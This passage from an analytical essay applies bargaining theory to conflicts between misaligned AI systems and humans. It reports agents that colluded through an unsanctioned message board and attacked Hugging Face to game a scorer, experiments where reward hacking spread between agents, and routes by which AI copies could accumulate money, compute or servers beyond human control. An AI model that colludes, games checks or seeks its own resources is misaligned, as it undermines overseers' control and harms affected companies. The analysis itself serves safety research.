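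Chip purchases have nevertheless brought the possible number of copies into the range he described, a decade before his date. Epoch AI's totals correspond to between 14 million and 570 million copies on fewer than half the world's AI chips. Those would be copies of many models, belonging to many companies, but his argument requires them to be on the same side. Cold Takes states this premise openly, asking readers to suppose that AI systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity." It makes the same assumption when it answers the objection that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. If the systems collectively have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate, it argues, their total number and resources are what matter.

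Dean (2025) gave a more detailed forecast in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He expected the leading company to run 300,000 copies for research in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, using only 6% of its computing power. With further efficiency gains, he thought it could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

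Dean also calculated how running copies faster reduces their number and total output. A thousand of the specialized chips he expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second. The developer could instead spread each set of copies over ten chips and run just 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. This would cut total output by more than 90%, so a developer that needs quick answers may run far fewer copies than its chips could support.

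So far the hardware has followed the forecast closely. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts sales by then at about 20 million and the number in operation at about 16 million, if installation takes three months. Dean expected the leading company to average 1 million over 2025, and OpenAI went from about 390,000 to 1.74 million that year. His copy numbers are for 2027, so nobody can check them yet. They also depend on model size. By the same scaling as before, 6% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could have run about 2 million Kimi-sized coding agents at 35 tokens per second, but Dean had much larger and faster models in mind.

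### One copy has almost no leverage

More copies do more work, but bargaining power comes from what a party can withhold. A copy that refuses to work withholds very little, because the developer can start another from the same weights.

Economists have studied the same problem among workers. In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (1988), Horn and Wolinsky asked when two groups of workers do better by forming one union than by bargaining separately, and found that it depends on whether the groups can replace each other.

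A simplified version shows why. Suppose a firm earns R if both groups work and r if only one does. When they bargain separately, each group can threaten to take away only R − r, because the other group would stay at work. If every bargain splits the gain equally, each group gets (R − r)/2 and the two together get R − r. A single union can threaten to take away the whole of R, so it gets R/2. Joining together pays when R/2 is more than R − r, that is, when one group alone could earn the firm more than half of R. With R set at 100, the workers' total share is:

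| What the firm earns with one group | Workers' total if separate | Workers' total as one union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (perfect substitutes) | 0 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 (each needs the other) | 80 | 50 |

Copies of one model belong in the top row because they have the same skills, and a replacement can usually pick up an unfinished task from a saved record. In the bargaining model, the loss w that people suffer when one copy stops is close to zero, even if stopping all of them would cause an enormous loss. That larger loss gives the AI side leverage only if the copies would stop together.

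Random refusals don't achieve this. If each attempt at a task fails with probability q, independently of the others, the developer needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average to complete it. A model that refuses half the time doubles the number of attempts, and one that refuses nine times in ten multiplies it by ten. That is expensive, but the developer can make up for it by using more chips. If something about the task itself makes the model refuse, every attempt will fail, and more chips won't help.

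### Agreement and shared dispositions

An employer who replaces a striking worker hires someone with different debts and loyalties, who may need the job more, whereas a developer who replaces one copy of a model with another gets the same weights. The new copy has the same skills, but if the old one refused to work because of a stable disposition, the new one is likely to refuse too. Copies can therefore act together, as a union does, without communicating with each other.

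Explicit coordination lets a group choose when to act, divide up the work and change its demands when circumstances change. But it needs a communication channel, which people can monitor or cut. The members also have to trust one another, and each has a reason to let the others do the work.

Shared dispositions avoid most of these problems and remain just as strong when the copies are isolated. But a copy working alone can't tell whether the others have also refused, or whether people have already met some demand. It can only respond to what it sees, so a developer may get the work done by rewording the request, hiding its purpose or breaking it into harmless-looking parts. The developer can also retrain the model, which changes every future copy at once in a way no employer can change a workforce.

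Shared dispositions also matter for peaceful settlements. A promise from one copy would be worthless if the others ignored it, so Redwood Research would train the model on documents about the deal. If that works, an offer that one copy accepts is in effect an offer to all of them, and the developer deals with one party rather than thousands.

All this assumes that copies with the same weights behave alike on the issue in dispute, but copies with different instructions, histories and collaborators may act very differently. There is evidence from 2026 on how copies behave once they can see one another's work.

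### The agents that organized themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, sent two staff members to OpenAI for a total of six days, along with Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt.

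Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they shared the aim of getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. A general way of fooling the scorer would help them all, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents soon divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed parts of this work on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing an action or calling a halt, but still got in each other's way and sometimes came into conflict. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack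 as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought the attack would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their "peers."

Some agents also accepted losses for the group by running experiments that risked ruining their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the results. Every union has difficulty getting members to make this kind of sacrifice, since a worker who strikes gives up wages for a raise that everyone will get. However, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told some of them that they had no score left to lose, so many of the volunteers were giving up less than it might seem.

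METR judges that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. This is good evidence that joint action can raise the AI side's chance of prevailing (p in the bargaining model). The case also shows that isolation can fail at a leading developer. It is much weaker evidence about withholding work to win concessions, because the agents made no demands and their common aim came from the test. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

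We also cannot tell from the data how typical these agents were. METR studied only agents that used the board, so it is unclear how many others found it but did not use it. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable.

The group was also fragile. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the runs ended at the same time, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR does not know why the runs ended. A coalition of copies lasts only as long as its members keep running, and people control whether they do unless the copies can secure their own chips.

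### How conduct spreads between copies

Copies can also come to act alike by imitation, without a plan or coordinator. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with an error in one of its visible tests, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

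Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted." When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated.

Agents copied a cheat far more often when it was marked as accepted than when it was marked as rejected. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But in one experiment where an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still used it, perhaps partly because the record showed them code that worked.

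Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, even without an example to copy. Among team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. The first cheat in a team can therefore come from how people describe the task.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

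The main lesson for bargaining is that tests of single copies can miss how a group will behave. The weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same, but a behavior that was rare in isolation became nearly universal in the group. A developer that measured how often one copy refused or sabotaged a task could therefore underestimate how often a thousand connected copies would do so.

This is still far from collective bargaining, though. Each agent that cheated stood to gain, since its code would pass, and none had to give anything up for the others. In a strike, each participant has to accept a loss for the sake of the group. The experiments hint slightly that refusal spreads less easily than cheating. When an honest agent left a note in the record saying that it had stopped because of the faulty test, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. Leaving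 such a note was within the rules, so we can learn little about defiance from this result, but agents did not imitate a teammate merely because it had declined to finish.

The common behavior was also easy to disrupt in some conditions. Honest agents who posted warnings in the networks kept cheating to 12%. In a smaller experiment with unlabeled code, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12 agents, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings had much less effect once the cheat had been accepted in the record, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning.

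Habits did not carry over strongly to fresh agents either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Wiping copies' histories between tasks might therefore undo much of what they pick up from one another, but it would not change a disposition that is in the weights.

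### Different models as a safeguard

If copies of one model tend to act alike, people can reduce the risk by using several different models. This is Emerson's remedy of cultivating other sources of supply. It addresses shared dispositions directly, because a replacement with different weights may not have the same reason to refuse.

Vaid found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% in OpenAI's gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. A team that mixed these models would probably be harder to draw into cheating than a team of gpt-5.6-luna alone, although none of the experiments tested a mixed team.

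Treating one model as the reliable one would be a mistake. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Models with different names don't necessarily act independently either. An accepted cheat raised cheating in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two small open models from other companies. In the Hugging Face attack, an internal OpenAI model carried out most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it, by Greenblatt's estimate. Models that learn from much of the same text by similar methods may well share the disposition that people were trying to guard against by using different models. If different models can communicate, they can also coordinate explicitly, even when their dispositions differ.

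The models in the mix must also be able to do each other's jobs. Suppose a company uses one model to write its software and another to check it, and can't release anything without both. This company is in the bottom row of the union table, where either supplier can stop the whole business and the two can extract more in total by bargaining separately than as one. To weaken the models' position, the company would need two models that can each do both jobs.

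A substitute model also needs chips to run on. A developer that owns several models can load another onto the same machines, but its customers may get an older or weaker one. A rival company may not have enough spare capacity to run its own model as the substitute. Epoch AI estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to supply them. A rival that already rations its own customers at busy hours could not immediately replace another developer's millions of copies, even if its model were willing and trustworthy.

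## Access to tools, accounts and money

However many copies of a model run, they affect the world only through what people let them use or what they get hold of themselves. A language model produces text. Software around it watches for requests in an agreed format, such as a command to run or a web page to fetch, carries them out and returns the result. A permission is a kind of request that this software will carry out. Five permissions matter most in a dispute:

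| Permission | What it adds to the AI's power | How easily people can take it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network access | A better chance of prevailing, because copies can reach targets, tools and one another | An operator can cut the connection in seconds but cannot recall data that has already left |
| Running code | A better chance of prevailing, because the AI can build and test its own tools, and higher costs for people if it deletes or corrupts files | Stopping the process is easy, but programs it installed elsewhere may keep running |
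| Credentials (passwords and keys) | Mostly higher costs for people, because credentials open email, customer records and live systems | Easy for a known key, hard if the AI has copied keys or issued new ones |
| Authority to spend | A better chance of prevailing, because the AI can buy computing power, services and human help | Canceling a card is quick, but recovering the money may not be possible |
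| Starting further copies | A better chance of prevailing, because more copies do more work | Easy on the developer's own machines, but elsewhere the machines' owner has to act |

People can usually withdraw a permission much faster than they can undo what an AI has done with it. Access therefore helps an AI most before anyone knows there is a dispute. Once people know, they can close its accounts, and it keeps only what it has already moved out of their reach. Small permissions can also combine into a large one. An agent with a $500 budget and permission to open accounts online could rent a server that its developer cannot switch off.

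Withdrawing an AI system's access can also hurt the people who withdraw it. If an agent and a company's billing system use the same key, canceling the key stops both.

Coding agents in 2025 and 2026 commonly had the first two permissions. They edited project files, ran commands and downloaded software packages, while their users chose which actions needed approval. Users who tired of approving commands one at a time could approve whole categories in advance. Agents for customer service or bookkeeping typically ran less code but worked inside more valuable accounts, where they could answer email, change records or issue refunds up to a limit.

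### How agents pay for things

Ordinary payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the official site of the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. When an agent starts a payment by itself, the seller and the bank need other evidence that it had authority to pay. AP2, an open standard led by Google, is one of several recent attempts to provide that evidence. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an overview by the law firm Fenwick, also lists protocols from the crypto exchange Coinbase and from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo.

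A newer version of AP2 allows payments with no human present, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. For example, a user might tell an agent in advance to buy tickets as soon as they go on sale. In September 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that an agent can use without checking in before each purchase. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cardholder can cap the spending, restrict the agent to certain retailers or require approval. Mastercard keeps a record of what the cardholder authorized, but it did not tell Sataua who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside those instructions.

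Shoppers have been slow to let AI systems buy things on their own. In a survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of American and British fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. Most agent purchases still needed human approval in mid-2026, according to CoinGecko's *Top Agent Cards for 2026* (2026).

Agents also buy from other software, often for less than a cent. Cards are poorly suited to such small payments because of their fees. Stripe's standard online rate in the United States, for example, is 2.9% plus 30 cents, which exceeds any payment of a few cents (*The Web4 Agent Economy*, 2026). In June 2026 Mastercard announced a separate network for small payments between agents (Weiss, 2026, *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*). An older option, x402, uses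 stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar. When an agent requests a paid resource, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorization, and an intermediary submits it to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee.

Because blockchains are public, researchers can measure how much agents use x402. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base over 280 days ending in June 2026. These totaled only $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each, and most had little to do with agents buying things from strangers. About 21% went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining 15% were genuine.

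At most $20.3 million of the total value could have been genuine, and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. Anyone could have reproduced the entire count for about $356,000 in transaction fees, which the intermediaries would have paid. There were also fewer sellers than the listings suggested. The main catalog advertised 25,163 resources on Base, but they led to just 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more. By mid-2026, agents had the technical means to trade with one another, but they still traded very little.

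An AI system needs more than access to money to run a business. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payment to an account it had made up. A second phase later that year, with newer models and better business software, largely stopped the losses. Both phases tested whether a model could manage money, but they showed little about whether it could keep any, since people could have ended the experiment at any time.

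### Spending money and keeping it

An agent can do a lot of business without having its own money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) recommends that companies keep the funds with their finance department and let agents make approved payments within limits on the amount, purpose and recipient.

An AI's disagreement point, meaning what it has if bargaining fails, depends on whether it controls money itself or only has permission to spend someone else's. Suppose one agent may spend $1 million a month on its employer's card and another controls a crypto wallet holding $10,000. If the employer cancels the card in a dispute, the first agent has only what it already bought, while the second still has $10,000. No AI is the legal owner of a wallet, but anyone who holds the private key can spend from it.

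Few agents seem to be in the second position. Ling and colleagues note that companies providing agent wallets usually hold them for their users and top them up from one central treasury. An agent can do without this treasury only if it can earn more than it spends, and the x402 figures suggest that very few could have earned that much by selling to other agents.

A spending limit still leaves some danger. An agent could spend its allowance on things it can use later, such as prepaid computing time or a person's future help. It could also waste the money, which harms its employer without strengthening the agent. A monthly cap limits both, but it does less to prevent an agent from slowly accumulating resources through what looks like normal business.

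### Bargaining over things that bring power

The problem is more serious in deals with misaligned AIs, because the AI is supposed to keep what it gets. If people give it money, compute or copies, it may have more bargaining power in the next deal.

States have the same problem with land. Territory is valuable in itself and also supports an army, so a state that gives some to a neighbor makes that neighbor stronger. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, asked whether this must lead to war. One might expect it to, since the stronger neighbor cannot credibly promise to stop demanding more.

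In Fearon's model, two states share a territory. In each period, state 1 announces a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole territory permanently, and fighting harms both sides. State 1's chance of winning depends on the share it held in the previous period, because it needs time to turn new land into military strength. Both sides know all this. He also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, that they can divide the territory as finely as they want, and that a tiny change in territory makes only a tiny change in the odds of winning.

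To apply this to AI, let the AI be state 1 and humans state 2. They divide resources worth 1 in every period, and the AI's share is x. Its chance of winning is p(x), a conflict costs humans c<sub>H</sub>, and δ is again the weight on the next period. If humans fight now, they expect

[1 − p(x<sub>old</sub>)] / (1 − δ) − c<sub>H</sub>

If they accept the AI's new demand and keep open the option of fighting next period, they expect

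(1 − x<sub>new</sub>) + δ{[1 − p(x<sub>new</sub>)] / (1 − δ) − c<sub>H</sub>}

The first term is what humans keep this period. The second is the value of fighting next period, after the concession has made the AI stronger. The AI's best demand makes the two expressions equal, since humans will accept that much and no more. Such a demand exists because the odds change smoothly, though it may be very small, and in some cases the AI has to give something back. The AI prefers this demand to fighting because fighting would destroy value. War therefore never happens in the model, even though the AI cannot promise to stop making demands.

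In an invented example, δ is 0.9, a conflict costs humans 1, and the AI's chance of winning equals its share of resources, which starts at 10%. Fighting now is worth 0.9/0.1 − 1 = 8 to humans. If they let the AI's share rise to 11%, they get 0.89 now and 0.9 × (0.89/0.1 − 1) = 7.11 from the future, which also adds up to 8. So they give up one percentage point. The same calculation applies in each later period, and after 90 periods the AI has everything.

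So gradual concessions can stay peaceful and still end very badly. At every step humans get only what a fight would have given them, and the AI captures the whole benefit of avoiding one. More patient humans would give up less each time. In this example each concession equals c<sub>H</sub>(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>, so raising δ to 0.99 shrinks it from 1 percentage point to 0.01.

The slide stops on its own if extra resources do little to improve the odds. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.25 + 0.5x, so an extra percentage point of resources adds only half a point, and the other numbers are unchanged, the AI's share settles at 70%. If an extra point of resources instead adds more than a point to the odds, small advantages grow, and the side that starts far enough ahead gradually pushes the other out. Fearon finds that these patterns largely hold when neither side has the sole right to make offers.

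### Where a sudden jump breaks the peace

The argument fails if a small concession can greatly change the odds. Fearon imagines two countries separated by a river. Each can defend itself while it holds its own bank, but neither can safely concede even a small piece of it, because a foothold across the river would let the other country quickly conquer the rest.

Suppose the AI holds 5% of resources and has a 20% chance of winning a conflict, but any further gain would raise that chance to 50%. Each side loses 1 if they fight, and δ is still 0.9. Fighting is worth 0.2/0.1 − 1 = 1 to the AI, more than the 0.5 it would get from keeping 5% forever. Humans expect 0.8/0.1 − 1 = 7 from fighting now. If they concede even a little, they get about 0.95 this period and 0.9 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 3.6 afterward, for a total of 4.55. They therefore refuse, and the two sides fight. Both sides would do better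 if the AI permanently held 15%, which would be worth 1.5 to it and 8.5 to humans. But once it had 15%, the AI would have a 50% chance of winning and therefore a reason to ask for more.

Concessions that come in large units cause the same trouble, since each one shifts the odds by a fixed amount. Patience makes this worse, because if the other side won't accept the present division, a side that cares enough about the future will fight rather than make even the smallest possible concession, however small it is.

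This result is part of the reason Goldstein worries about sudden gains in AI capabilities, but the parallel is loose. In the 1996 model, power shifts only when one side concedes something, so humans can prevent a jump by refusing to concede. Training a better AI can cause a jump without any concession. The result therefore applies more directly to deciding how to pay an AI than how fast to train one.

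The point of no return may well be the first copy that people cannot switch off. The attack on Hugging Face faded once the coordinators' runs ended, but a group with even a few copies on machines it controlled could have continued and started more copies. Letting an AI control one server might matter more than paying it ten times as much in charitable donations.

### What different payments hand over

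The model also gives humans a reason to offer more, and sooner, of the things that an AI values but cannot use against them. If the disputed resource has no effect on power, humans in the first example would raise the AI's share from 10% to 20% at once, and it would stay there. If the resource brings power, they concede one percentage point per period, so the AI's share takes ten periods to reach 20% and then keeps growing.

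The forms of payment that Redwood Research and others discuss differ a great deal in this respect:

| Form of payment | Usable power it gives the AI | When the AI gets that power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation with human trustees | Some, through the trustees' spending and advocacy | Soon after the donation, but only as fast as trustees agree to act |
| Escrow until a later settlement | Almost none while the money is locked up | After people can judge whether the AI kept its word |
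| Money for approved uses only | Little, if someone checks where it goes | At once, within the approved uses |
| Compute without network access | Little beyond time to think, unless people act on its output | At once |
| Compute with network access and free choice of tasks | A lot, since the AI can run copies that act for it | At once |

A foundation puts human trustees in charge of money held for the AI. Redwood Research would bar the trustees from doing anything illegal or actively endangering humanity. The law was not designed to bind trustees to an AI's interests, so the arrangement depends heavily on choosing people who take the job seriously. But such trustees also give the AI power, because they can hire lawyers, fund campaigns and speak for it in public. A large endowment would let them do so for decades.

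Holding a payment in escrow gives the AI a claim on a large sum that it can't use as leverage in a present dispute. By the time the money is released, humans should be in a more stable position. The AI would still gain leverage now if it could borrow against its claim or promise part of it to people who help it, so the terms would have to forbid both.

Restrictions on use work best when the AI's goal is narrow. Checking that a donation reached an animal charity is much easier than checking that a general budget went only to harmless purposes. A restriction that lists forbidden uses and permits everything else is dangerous because an AI may find a use that nobody thought to forbid.

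Compute varies most in how much power it gives an AI. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might want computing power to reflect on its own values, or eventually to run copies of itself in a data center with particular inputs. Either use could be nearly harmless on an isolated machine, but copies with network access are a workforce. Storing a model's weights instead of deleting them gives the AI much less power, since people still decide whether the model ever runs again.

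Money and rented computing time can be divided into very small amounts, which makes it easier to avoid jumps, as the model implies the parties should. People could pay in installments, check the AI's conduct after each one and stop if it broke the deal. The AI's side of the deal is harder to divide. It can report security holes one by one, but it can't take back the disclosure that it is misaligned. An AI that confesses first and is paid in installments therefore bears most of the risk.

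### Whether a harmless payment can motivate an AI

Money, compute and copies would help an AI with almost any goal, which makes them attractive as payment but also useful to the AI in a dispute. A payment that gives the AI no power, such as a harmless donation, may be too weak to change its behavior. The AI might turn it down and keep its small chance of taking control.

Redwood Research replies that many goals take few resources to satisfy. A misaligned AI might care about its own well-being in some easily met sense, or about a near-term cause such as animal welfare. It might want matter arranged in some odd way but care little about the amount. It might also dislike aggression enough to prefer a deal. The researchers guess that most of what AIs might value would be unrelated to human values rather than directly opposed to them, so a deal would mainly require humans to give up resources.

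Nobody yet knows how common such goals would be among misaligned AIs. The AIs that are easiest to pay may also have the least reason to seize power. A deal with one of them could still be useful, because an AI with modest goals may sabotage safety research to avoid being retrained, or may have information about more dangerous systems.

An AI that always wants more resources is harder to satisfy, but it doesn't necessarily need them soon. If it has little chance of taking over, it could prefer a modest share of resources in the distant future to attempting a takeover. Redwood Research notes that such an AI's help might greatly reduce the risk from later systems, so humans could offer it a lot in return. Holding the payment in escrow can keep even a large one from making the AI more powerful in the meantime.

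People deciding how to pay this kind of AI must trade power against trust, more than power against motivation. If they pay it in compute now, it can verify the payment by using the compute, but by then it already has the power. Promising to pay after the danger has passed gives it no power now, but it must trust people to pay when they no longer need anything from it. They could offer more to make up for its doubt, though Redwood Research warns that an implausibly large offer may look like a trick.

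Small payments that people make right away avoid much of this difficulty. Redwood Research recommends them where an AI can immediately show better behavior, partly to build a record of kept promises. A donation that reaches a charity the same afternoon gives the AI no additional power, and the AI needs little trust in people if it can confirm the donation. But a donation motivates only an AI that cares about the charity, and in the trial with Claude 3 Opus, offering money had no more effect than offering a hearing.

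## Infrastructure and people that cannot easily do without AI

The more people rely on an AI system, the more they stand to lose in a conflict with it, even if the system itself hasn't changed. The economist Albert Hirschman described the same kind of power between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade can strengthen a country directly by supplying oil or steel for its army, which Hirschman called the supply effect. It can also give the country power over its trading partners because it could stop trading with them, which he called the influence effect. A country that would suffer badly if a partner cut it off has reason to keep that partner happy, even without a threat.

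In Hirschman's account, influence grows with how much the dependent country gains from the trade and how long and painful its adjustment would be if the trade stopped. It also grows with the number of people who live off the trade, since they press their own government to stay on good terms with the trading partner. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so stopping it would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria but only minor disruption in Germany.

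Economists mostly ignored the book when it came out, as Barry Eichengreen recounts, but it has lately become central to the study of trade as a tool of power. Liu and Yang (2025) tested its ideas on modern data. They found that two countries negotiate more when threats to disrupt trade become more credible, and that countries whose relations are worsening adjust their trade to gain more of this power before the next dispute. A power-seeking AI might likewise encourage people to rely on it before it had any use for their reliance.

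In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly an outside change hurts a country before it adjusts its policies. Vulnerability is how badly the country is still hurt after it has done what it can to adapt. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a rise in its price. If one can switch to domestic supplies at moderate expense and the second has no alternative, the second is much more vulnerable.

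An office whose chatbot fails is sensitive to the failure, but it may have a replacement within hours. A water company is vulnerable to a failure of its control software if everyone who could run the pumps by hand has retired.

### What a stoppage would cost

A simple estimate of w, the loss people suffer when an AI's work stops, is

w = L × D + H

The switching cost is L × D + H. L is the loss per day while nothing replaces the system, and D is the number of days until a substitute works. The substitute can be another model, older software or people. H is lasting harm, which includes deaths, corrupted records, customers who never come back and the one-time expense of switching.

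The table applies this to three systems, first for the loss of one model and then for the loss of all similar AI. Every input is invented for illustration.

| System | Loss per day | If one model stops | If all such AI stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot for 1,000 office workers | $20,000 | 1 day, no lasting harm: **$20,000** | 20 days, no lasting harm: **$400,000** |
| Coding agents at a company with 500 engineers | $250,000 | 4 days plus $0.5 million: **$1.5 million** | 120 days plus $5 million: **$35 million** |
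| Control system for a regional power grid | $200 million | Half a day plus $20 million: **$120 million** | 10 days plus $500 million: **$2.5 billion** |

The software company takes far longer than the grid to recover from losing all its AI, because it has to hire people and relearn its code. The grid's failure still does much more harm overall, because each day without power is so damaging.

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power around midday, and most customers had it back by the next morning. The Spanish employers' federation CEOE estimated the cost at about €1.6 billion. AI had nothing to do with the blackout, but any system whose failure could cause a similar one would have a very large L.

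Suppose people and a misaligned AI are in a dispute over something worth $10 billion. If the AI runs the grid and people cannot run it themselves for ten days, w is 0.25 of the prize. With a standby system that takes over in half a day, w is 0.012 of the prize. People would concede much more in the first case.

The formula assumes that each day without a system does equal harm, which is often wrong. Being paid a day late is an irritation for most people, but a month's delay in payroll can make some of them lose their homes. In a blackout, hospitals may manage until their generators run out of fuel. For some systems, the first few days do almost no harm because the work can wait, which gives people time to find a substitute before the losses mount.

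Substitutes also tend to arrive in stages. If a replacement does 80% of the work after a week, a fifth of the daily loss continues until a better one is available. If none ever is, the remaining loss belongs in H. This is what Keohane and Nye meant by vulnerability.

### Depending on AI and depending on one model

The last two columns of the table differ by a factor of about 20. The size of that gap depends on the invented numbers, but almost any product with competitors would have a gap. A society could come to depend completely on AI without any single model having much leverage, just as a city needs food but no one grocer can dictate terms to it. If a rival model can take over within a day, the first model can withhold only a day's work.

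Measures of how widely people use AI are therefore a poor guide to the bargaining position of any particular system. The useful number is D for that system. Organizations rarely learn its value because they seldom have to remove a model that works, though the US military had to in 2026.

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. For a time, Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a data platform that the contractor Palantir runs for the military. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes."

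In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialized government uses. On February 27, President Trump ordered agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but the same announcement allowed six months to phase it out. Citing newspaper reports, Futurism's *Killer Claude* says the military kept using Claude through Maven during its offensive in Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that one such use came within hours of the ban.

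Replacement took longer than the six months. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago." Michael expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had originally aimed for the end of August. Citing the BBC, 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by October 5, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

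So D was about 220 days for the whole organization and somewhat less for Maven. Changing the model itself took almost none of that time. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that models are simple to swap. The slow work was removing each integration separately and getting every replacement through a security review before it could be used on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months."

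Kahn also expected some harm during the changeover. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. With a new model, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. The heaviest users had the most to relearn because they had built the most elaborate routines around Claude.

220 days is a poor guide to a sudden stoppage. Claude kept working during most of the transition, so the Pentagon never bore the full daily loss. It also had months to spare and so little reason to rush. In an emergency, it could have waived some reviews. Claude's role was also undemanding. Kahn describes it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than a free-roaming agent, with no connection to weapons. A system that ran logistics by itself would be harder to remove.

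Michael said the transition had "been great" and that troops using Maven preferred the newer ChatGPT models. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells Maven, so both had an interest in saying the change had gone well.

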